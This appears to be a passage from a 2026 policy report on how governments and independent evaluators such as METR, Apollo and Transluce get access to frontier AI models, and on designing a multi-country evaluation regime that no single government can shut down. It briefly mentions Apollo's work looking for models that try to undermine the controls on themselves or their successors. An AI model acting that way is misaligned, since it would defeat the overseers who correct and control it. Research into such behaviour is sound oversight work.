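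The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act makes it responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act must also ensure that qualified independent evaluators have adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

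No single EU government can repeal the Act, so the office has some of the protection that the CMIP office gets from ESA's many members. The EU office's powers apply mainly to models that companies offer in the EU. A company could leave it with much less to examine by keeping its best model out of the EU for a while or using it only internally. The US government has also pressed the EU to relax its digital rules, so the office is exposed to American politics even though it takes no American money.

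| Body | Legal basis | Yearly budget | Staff | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | executive decision | $10m | small, with recent departures | voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | ministerial decision | about $80m | over 100 technical staff in 2025 | voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act | part of the Commission's budget | over 125 in 2025 | legal powers and a voluntary code |
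| International network | informal agreement | none of its own | employed by its members | through its members |

The British figure comes from the Associated Press's estimate that the American centre has about an eighth of the British centre's budget. The United States therefore spends far less on public testing than Britain, even though it has most of the leading AI companies and Britain has few.

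The international network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could download that model, so the members could practise using common methods without asking a company to let several governments examine an unpublished one.

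In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Within a year, the American centre, the British institute and the network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Like ESGF, the network has no agreement obliging members to stay. ESGF's members had data to share, but many of this network's members have no leading AI model of their own and no guaranteed way to test anyone else's.

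### What the companies let evaluators see

Private evaluators fill part of the gap, and some now have more money than CAISI, the American government's centre. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISI's yearly budget, although donors may pay it over several years. A president cannot stop that money by withholding an appropriation, but METR still needs AI companies to give it access to their models.

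METR's terms of access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, followed older terms that the reviewers had already agreed to. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto still mattered, because readers would not have known about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

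On 15 October Anthropic had announced a different arrangement, which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic may require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

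In an encouraging early case, an evaluator used a company's own data to disagree with it in public. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether the redactions affected important findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

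OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task and its own limits on access. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The main arrangements at the two companies are:

| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | internal tools and information, much as an employee would | narrow redactions, no veto |
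| METR at OpenAI | saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | redactions and possible delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | a few models, including at least one unreleased, and selected internal tests | redactions; nothing about unreleased models |

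OpenAI keeps considerable control over its six-week project with Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but it relies on OpenAI for computing, equipment and desks. It is allowed to tell the public what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints.

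Under the ban on publishing results about unreleased models, if Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI was using only internally, the committee would learn about it but the public would not. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. According to its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo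 may say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce states in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports this criticism. Mowshowitz also doubts that the fourth assessor, Goodfire, is much of an outside check. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main audience for its findings.

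These arrangements are still a clear improvement. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but examining a training run from the inside gives evaluators much more information. However, two of the new projects last only weeks or months, and each company can decline to renew.

Some laws will make it harder for companies to refuse outside checks. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to MINT Research, developers of the most advanced models will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Congress could still override the state law before then. Auditing a company's compliance is also different from comparing several companies' models.

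### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, or twenty times the American centre's budget.

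Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what evaluators should see and report. Its conditions for independence include that an evaluator hold no shares in the company it reviews and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but a small non-profit would find that harder, which may be why Transluce refuses payment. An evaluator that takes no money from companies needs donors, though, and they can also withdraw their funding.

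A government could replace METR's donors within a budget year if it wanted to, but no amount of British or German money would entitle METR to work inside Anthropic.

### International assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to an IPCC report. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

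The British government pays for the International AI Safety Report and hosts its secretariat in the AI Security Institute. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, have named representatives to its advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, which came out anyway because governments do not have to approve the text. A British withdrawal would be more dangerous, because the report could lose both its funding and its staff.

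In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and are to summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their first report was due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July.

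The vote shows that the United States could not stop the panel from starting work. But the panel does not test models and has no right to see unpublished ones. Like the International AI Safety Report, it must rely on what companies, evaluators and academics publish. If CAISI publishes nothing and a company redacts its evaluators' findings, the panel and the report both have less evidence to draw on.

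Britain now wants a political agreement as well. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

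The compact is only a proposal. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States or China could block it or insist on weaker wording. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. If they do, the AI Security Institute may wait longer for its own legal basis, and until then its work will still depend on voluntary access.

### Where the climate comparison fails

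CMIP compares models from many countries, so if the US government closed GFDL, scientists could still compare dozens of others. Most of the leading AI models belong to a handful of companies in the United States, and most of their closest rivals are Chinese. If the leading American companies stopped admitting foreign evaluators, the British institute would have few of the most capable models to test, even if it kept its budget and all its staff.

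The German copy of American climate data would survive any action by the US government. But an AI evaluator usually sends questions to a model on the company's own computers, and can save the answers but not the model. Once the company retires the model or closes the account, outside evaluators can't repeat the test or run a new one.

METR has come closest to a CMIP-style comparison. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the written reasoning the models produce before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. It plans to repeat the exercise. Researchers who doubt the public report have to trust METR, because they can't download the underlying files and do their own analysis as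 they can in CMIP.

Models that anyone can download are an important exception. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that are set in training and that a model needs to run. An evaluator with enough computers can test such a model without permission and keep a copy permanently. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek, one of those companies, described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leaders. Tests of downloadable models can therefore give some warning about abilities that will soon be widespread, but they come too late to catch a danger that appears first in an unreleased American model.

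Secrecy is also sometimes justified in AI evaluation, as it rarely is in climate science. A criminal could misuse a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, while a rainfall projection carries no similar risk. A government may have good reasons to classify a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. But secrecy can also hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. When CAISSI stopped publishing, security and politics were both possible explanations, whereas a climate centre that stopped publishing couldn't credibly cite security.

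Governments can use the law to restrict access too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that would have required licences to send the weights of some unpublished models abroad. The Trump administration withdrew them that May, before companies had to comply. Foreign evaluators who test a model over the internet don't need its weights, but a future rule could cover that kind of access. Even without a rule, an official could ask a company to stop cooperating with evaluators. A company that wants government contracts or permission to build data centres would have reason to agree.

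Companies depend only partly on their home government, and some have their own reasons to keep working with evaluators. They want to sell in Europe, where the AI Act applies, and a favourable outside report may reassure customers. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. These incentives could preserve evaluators' access during a political dispute, but they are weakest when a company expects a poor result.

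Interruptions do more damage to AI evaluation than to climate model comparison because AI companies replace their models quickly. A climate centre that loses a year can still contribute to CMIP7. METR published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2. An evaluator who lost access that summer and regained it in the winter would have missed the whole period in which her results could have affected a release.

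## Designing an AI evaluation regime that one government cannot stop

Nobody has yet set up a standing body that tests competing AI models for several countries by common methods, though many people have proposed one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined four kinds of institution, including a commission to build agreement about AI's risks and an agency to set safety standards and monitor compliance. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

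The heads of the leading American companies would rather have the United States in charge, although a government that leads an evaluation body can also end it. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI has backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

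### The withdrawal test

Designers can find weak points by supposing, for each part of the regime, that one government orders it to stop tomorrow. They write down what would continue, for how long, and who could take over. A part passes if someone could take over before the work that continues also stops. The test is an inference from the climate cases, where the same order would have stopped some functions within days and left others untouched.

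The answers have to be specific. "Our partners would help" is not an answer, but a signed agreement with a named laboratory is.

Suppose Canada, Germany and the United States set up a regime with a budget of $40 million a year, about half of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The regime has its seat in Canada and its main computers and archive in Germany. The companies that own the leading models are in the United States, which pays 48% of the budget. Canada and Germany pay 20% each, and foundations pay the other 12%.

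### Legal seat and charter

| Legal form | Failure it prevents | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Office in a government agency | slow start; no access to state secrets | the government can close, rename or silence it |
| Private non-profit | dismissal of staff by order | no immunity from local law; needs grants or donors |
| Treaty organisation | sudden exit; orders to staff | years of negotiation; hard to amend |
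| UN body | suspicion that a few rich countries run it | slow, with many governments to satisfy |
| Network of national bodies | loss of everything with one host | nobody has to stay or fill a gap |

*AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a small independent institute, calls bodies housed in government "politically fragile" and gives the American centre as its example. Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw value in a UN process but wanted a separate, scientist-led body to assess advanced AI, because such a body could work faster and in more technical depth.

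Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues for governing AI through a network like the one that governs the internet. No single institution runs the internet. One body writes its technical standards, regional registries coordinate numbers such as IP addresses, and common protocols connect them.

A network is safer only if several members can do the essential work, and this is not yet true of the international network of AI institutes. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. In the 2025 test of ten languages, Singapore ran everything on its own platform and built the scoring tool. If it had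 dropped out halfway, the other members would still have had translators and analysts, but perhaps not a working test.

The quickest robust form for the three-country regime is probably a pair of non-profits with the same charter, one in Canada and one in Germany. Each would hold the methods, the data and the right to use the regime's name, and each could go to court in its own country, as UCAR did for NCAR. The charter would have to state when one takes over, for instance after the other has been unable to work for 30 days. This arrangement is an inference from the NCAR and IIASA cases. It would need two boards and two sets of accounts, and the boards might disagree over which is in charge. A treaty with a long notice period like ECMWF's could follow later, but waiting for one would leave the regime without a seat for years.

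Voters may reasonably object that a body no government can stop sounds undemocratic, because they elect a government partly to control what it pays for.

Part of the design is to separate measurement from rule-making. Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed an international panel that would inform governments' decisions without taking on regulatory powers. If evaluators found that a model could break into company networks, elected governments would still decide whether to restrict it. Each government could also leave the regime after giving notice, and a two-thirds majority could change the charter or close the body. A government would lose only the power to suddenly stop the work for everyone else.

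Choosing what to test is still a political decision, as Britain showed when it told its institute not to focus on bias. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an evaluator would lose the public's trust if it tested only for the dangers that worry industry and the security services and ignored ordinary people's concerns, such as jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Public interest groups are not elected either, so the objection still has some force, especially against an evaluator that also writes the rules.

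### Money and the reserve

A regime that loses a funder can keep working on its savings for a while. The number of months is:

T = 12R / (gB)

R is the reserve, B is the yearly budget and g is the share of the budget that the regime has lost, so the denominator, gB, is the yearly gap. With a $12 million reserve and a $40 million budget, a regime that lost the United States' 48% share could cover the gap for 12 × 12 / (0.48 × 40) = 7.5 months.

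| Who stops paying | Share lost | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48% | 7.5 |
| Germany | 20% | 18 |
| Germany and Canada together | 40% | 9 |
| Foundations | 12% | 30 |

Seven and a half months is too short to find a new funder. The Americans who rescued their country's seat at IIASA needed about a year and still could not raise the full dues. Eighteen months would probably be enough to find one, or at least to shrink in an orderly way.

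The formula works only if the other funders keep paying, which did not happen at IIASA. If the United States left and the other funders each cut their payments by a quarter, the regime would lose 61% of its funding and the reserve would last only 5.9 months. If the regime cut its spending by $8 million on the day the United States left, the reserve would last almost 13 months, but much of the saving would have to come from staff costs.

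Rearranging the formula gives the reserve a regime needs. To last two years after losing a funder that provides 48% of its budget, a regime would need $38.4 million, nearly a full year's budget. If the funder provided 20%, it would need $16 million. Limiting each funder to 20% therefore protects the regime more than a modest increase in savings would, but it requires at least five funders and means turning down money from any funder that offers more than the limit.

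The regime could also accept the large contribution and save part of it. Suppose it spends only $8 million of the $19.2 million that the United States pays each year. After one year, the reserve has grown from $12 million to $23.2 million. If the United States then leaves, the reserve can cover the $8 million annual gap for almost three years. However, the regime would do 28% less testing from the start, and the American government may well ask why so much of its money is unspent.

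If one government freezes the account that holds the reserve, R and T both fall to zero. The regime should therefore divide the reserve between banks in at least two countries and give both non-profits the right to spend it.

Private money could replace a missing government's funding, but the companies providing it might then gain the influence that the government lost. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid for the credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. The danger is real, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up their own standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

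Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools but use only neutral money to fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. These conditions remove the crudest kinds of pressure, but an evaluator might still go easy on a company whose money it wants next year. The regime should therefore apply the 20% limit to all AI companies together, because they have similar interests and could easily stop paying at the same time.

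### Staff and computing

NCAR lost specialists because the government announced a transfer, months before any transfer could happen. An evaluation body would probably lose them faster, since AI companies want the same people and pay well. Britain's institute has recruited good staff on lower pay than companies offer, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), but it did so with government backing.

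The regime could promise staff a year's pay if a funder gives notice, which would remove much of the reason to be the first to leave. It could not promise this to everyone, because if salaries take $24 million of the budget, a year's guarantee for all staff would commit twice the reserve. It would have to limit the promise to the people who are hardest to replace, and their colleagues would notice that they had been left out.

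A cheaper protection is to have two people in different countries who can do each essential job. Closing one office would then not end a test, but the two people would have to practise each other's work, which takes time away from testing. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working at an AI company. These measures would help, but they will take years.

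Computing is easier to replace. When evaluators test a closed model, the company's own computers run it. The evaluators need computers of their own to run downloadable models, build practice networks and score answers. They have three main options:

- Free credits from a cloud company cost nothing, but they run out and the company can refuse to renew them. Adan and colleagues found that IrokoBench, a test of AI in African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing.
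- Rented cloud computers are quick to obtain. They protect against the loss of one national machine, but the cloud company's home government may be able to interfere wherever the computers stand.
- Publicly owned computers give the regime more control, at a high fixed cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a possible "CERN for AI Safety", in which countries would pool money for shared research facilities.

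The three-country regime does not need anything on CERN's scale. It could use a German public computer for most of its work and reserve a smaller amount of time on a Canadian one. If Germany cut off access, testing would slow down, but the most urgent tests could continue on the Canadian computer.

### Test sets and secrets

If one institution holds all the questions, it can end a test by refusing to share them. But giving every member a readable copy makes a leak more likely, and a leak would soon make the test useless.

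Encryption offers a compromise in which each country would store the whole test set in encrypted form. The regime would split the key into three pieces, and opening the file would take any two of them. No government could then read, withhold or destroy the tests by itself, but two acting together could, as could a thief who obtained two pieces. Cryptographers have used this technique for decades, but applying it to AI test sets is another inference.

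Custody of the questions solves only part of the problem, because evaluators have to send them to the company to test its model. Anthropic, for instance, requires customer data from its Fable model to be kept for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A regime would need a promise from companies not to train on its questions, and money to write new ones regularly.

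Each member should also write and score some of the tests itself. In the network's third joint test, automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya had written new tasks on fraud and phishing but did not decide how they were scored. They recommend that each participant lead at least one category of tests and that the group check automatic scoring in every language.

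Some tests, such as those on nerve agents, have to stay with a government, because only a state has the laboratories, clearances and legal powers to handle them properly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the company, and classified details. They want these levels settled before the first classified finding, because more tends to be kept secret when nobody has defined the limits.

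If a government withdraws, the regime loses the classified tests in that government's custody. The regime can limit the loss by keeping its other tests separate, and by publishing that a classified test existed and has stopped, so that readers at least know what nobody is checking any more.

### Access to the models

The export rules that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025 would have covered the weights of some models, but not the use of those models over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further, with a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

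Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but this did not help Britain when it asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes a source close to President Trump as saying the request had "zero chance". Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that Europeans had lost access through a purely American decision, with no say in it and no way to appeal. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

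The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to identify what the company has released. One customer sued on 23 June. But UCAR waited 11 weeks for its injunction, and the June order lasted less than three, so even a strong case would probably not have won an injunction in time.

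Companies can refuse access without a government order. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let Britain's institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the earlier Mythos 5, after months of talks.

There are four main ways to make access more secure, and the companies' home government could interfere with all of them:

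| Method | Failure it prevents | Cost | What the home government could still block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or procurement condition | a company's refusal to be tested | companies may delay or withhold models | foreign testers' access, and sales in that market |
| Contract with the company | withdrawal between releases | bargaining over scope and redactions | the company's performance of the contract |
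| Mutual recognition of tests | the need for every country to have access | partners rely on tests they cannot repeat | the home laboratory's work or its publication |
| Testing in several jurisdictions | one laboratory's error, silence or closure | duplicated work and a greater risk of leaks | all the foreign teams at once |

A government can require outside testing before a company sells a model in its country, or before its own ministries buy one. The EU is closest to requiring it before sale. Its code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which proposes defined levels of access instead. Members of a shared evaluation regime could write one of those levels into their purchasing rules. Canada alone has limited leverage over an American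 company, but Canada and Germany would have more if they bought under the same rule.

An export order forbidding the test would leave the company unable to obey both governments. The purchasing countries could keep the untested model out of their ministries without fining the company for refusing the test. They would lose the use of the model, but they would avoid relying on one that nobody had checked for them.

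Nguyen and colleagues recommend putting several years of money and model access in the same contract, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one. Adan and colleagues want written, multi-year terms that give access directly to each participant, not only to the leading institute. A contract is the best protection against a company that changes its mind, but it is poor protection against a government. Rogoyski and Woodward (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that an administrative order can remove a model without notice and usually without any contractual remedy.

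Even so, the contract could limit the damage by requiring the company to tell evaluators about an order immediately, preserve the version they were testing, and restore access when the order ends. These terms are inferences from the June episode. They would cost the company little unless it had to keep a large retired model for a long time.

Laboratories that test ordinary products already rely on mutual recognition. National bodies accredit the laboratories and accept each other's accreditation under international arrangements, so a product need not repeat the same test in every country. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats membership of these arrangements as one indicator of a country's capacity for cross-border AI oversight. If AI testing worked the same way, an American laboratory would test an American model at home, and Germany would accept the result.

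An order against foreign access would not directly stop such a test if the testers were American citizens or permanent residents and the company could keep the model running for them. But the US government could silence a laboratory it owned, and CAISI has already stopped publishing. A private non-profit would be a better choice because it can sue the government, and one non-profit, METR, already has a team working inside Anthropic.

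Recognition also depends on laboratories measuring the same thing. The international network completed its first guidance on good practice only in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, countries would do better to recognise each other's methods and records than to accept a score by itself.

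Eleven jurisdictions now have an institute that tests AI models, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. If American, Canadian and German teams test the same model separately, a missing or altered result is much easier to notice. This protects well against pressure on one team, but it would have failed on 12 June, when a single letter applied to every foreigner.

The three-country regime would therefore need a permanent American team for access and foreign teams to check its work. It should also ask for an exemption before the next dispute. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which presents Rogoyski and Woodward's recommendations, calls for guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. The Commerce Department set a partial precedent when it exempted "certain trusted partners"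 from the Mythos restriction after two weeks. Such a list offers some protection, but the US government can remove partners from it.

If all access to closed models ended, evaluators could still test downloadable ones. According to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), Andrew Strait of Britain's institute put these five to seven months behind the leading models. Governments could restrict downloadable models too. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese ones at home. If the United States asked its allies to do the same, it would influence access to both closed and downloadable models.

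Evaluators might also ask a company to deposit a copy of a closed model abroad. This would preserve access best, but companies have a strong reason to refuse, because a thief could steal the whole product. The US government would also have a better legal case for blocking this, since sending weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a question does.

Another solution is to do research that doesn't require access to AI models. *AI Governance* proposes an institute of about 14 scholars, with a budget of $12 million, that would study companies, incentives and institutions. No export order could stop its work, but the institute could not determine whether a new model can attack a power grid.

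All this assumes that somebody pays attention to the results. A body without a powerful sponsor may be ignored, and one without American support would find it hard to see unreleased models at all. But Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. For models already on sale, customers may matter more than the sponsor. If several governments refuse to buy a model without a good report, the company has to take the report seriously. The concern about access to unreleased models is still largely right, and the purchasing rule gives companies only an indirect reason to cooperate there.

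### Results and publication

Since a company can retire a model at any time, the record of a test may be the only evidence left. The archive should hold the exact model version, settings, questions, answers and scoring code. Full copies in Germany and Canada would protect it against an order from either government, and checksums would reveal a changed file. Dangerous answers would need the same encryption as the tests. The regime would also have to pay someone to correct the records, or the copies would slowly become unreliable.

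One government can delay a report indefinitely if publication needs everyone's approval. It is safer to publish the report on a set date unless two-thirds of the board vote to postpone it. The company would have a fixed period to ask for the removal of trade secrets or security details, and the report would mark each removal. The publication rule is an inference from CAISSI's silence. It could occasionally require publication before a report's authors are happy with it, so the board should be able to label a result as provisional.

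Adan and colleagues recommend that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests and tools they helped build. If the right to publish separately were in writing, the German non-profit could publish even after a Canadian court had forbidden its partner to. The company might also sue in Germany, but it would have to win that case separately.

### Protecting what the regime may study

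A government that cannot close the regime may try to change its remit, as the Energy Department did with E3SM.

Fixed terms would slow a government's efforts to replace the leadership. A director could serve one six-year term and be removed only for misconduct, by a two-thirds vote. Board members' terms could end in different years, so that no single election changes the majority. CAISSI's rapid turnover of directors shows the danger of doing without fixed terms. However, a mediocre director may stay for six years.

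Outsiders could not easily detect the change at E3SM because they had no list of the experiments it would otherwise have run. An evaluation body could publish a plan each year before testing begins, listing the abilities it will test, the scoring rules and the models it hopes to include. A core set of tests would change only after a year's notice and a two-thirds vote. If the body then dropped tests for discrimination from the plan, anyone could see it. Companies could also see roughly what was coming, so the test questions would stay secret.

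Evaluators should also be required to report interference. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a protected channel for reporting it, penalties for companies that retaliate, and regular rotation of assessors who work with a single company. The requirement should also cover government requests, including informal ones such as a polite phone call suggesting that a test be dropped. The regime would publish a list of these requests every year.

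A national law could forbid staff to mention a government order. The regime can reduce this risk by giving colleagues in another country access to the same correspondence, because they may be free to report what the staff cannot. A lawyer would have to check this for each country. Some officials would probably stop writing things down.

Under these rules, the members can still agree openly that cyberattacks now matter more than bias. They have to be able to change priorities, or the regime will still be running its 2027 tests in 2035.

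### Testing the three-country example

With these protections in place, the withdrawal test gives the following results:

| Part | Order | What continues | For how long | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Canada closes the non-profit | the German non-profit | 18 months if Canada also stops paying | the German board |
| Money | the United States stops paying | the full programme | 7.5 months | new funders, or a smaller programme |
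| Staff | Canada closes the office | work in Germany and the United States | until the deputies are overloaded, perhaps a few months | trained deputies, then new staff |
| Computing | Germany cuts off its machines | urgent tests | as long as the Canadian reservation lasts | the Canadian computer, more slowly |
| Test sets | the United States keeps its piece of the key | all unclassified tests | until the questions leak or become outdated | Canada and Germany |
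| Model access | the United States bars foreign use | the American team's tests, if the company can keep the model running; tests of downloadable models | unknown (18 days in June 2026) | the American non-profit, or nobody |
| Results archive | Germany takes it offline | the Canadian copy | indefinitely, if someone maintains it | the Canadian archivists |
| Publication | Canada forbids a report | publication from Germany | indefinitely, unless a German court also forbids it | the German non-profit |

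Model access fails the test. The American team could keep access if an order barred only foreigners, but not if the company had to switch the model off for everyone. Funding also fails, because 7.5 months is too short to replace the American contribution, but the regime could fix this by saving part of that contribution. Staffing would pass only if the deputies had actually practised the work.

A government that wants to leave will usually take several steps at once, so the designers should also run the test country by country. If Germany stopped paying and cut off its computers on the same day, the missing contribution would be $8 million a year. If replacement computing cost another $4 million, the yearly gap would be $12 million and the reserve would last 12 months instead of 18. The United States could withdraw nearly half the money, bar foreign testers and put pressure on the American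 team in one week. The Canadian and German staff would then have 7.5 months of funding, a complete archive and only older or downloadable models to test.

The regime should rehearse losing a member government. Once a year, it could spend a week trying to produce a complete result without one member's computers, staff and passwords. The Energy Department's laboratories ran into thousands of faults when they copied their climate data in 2022. A planned exercise could expose similar problems before a government leaves.
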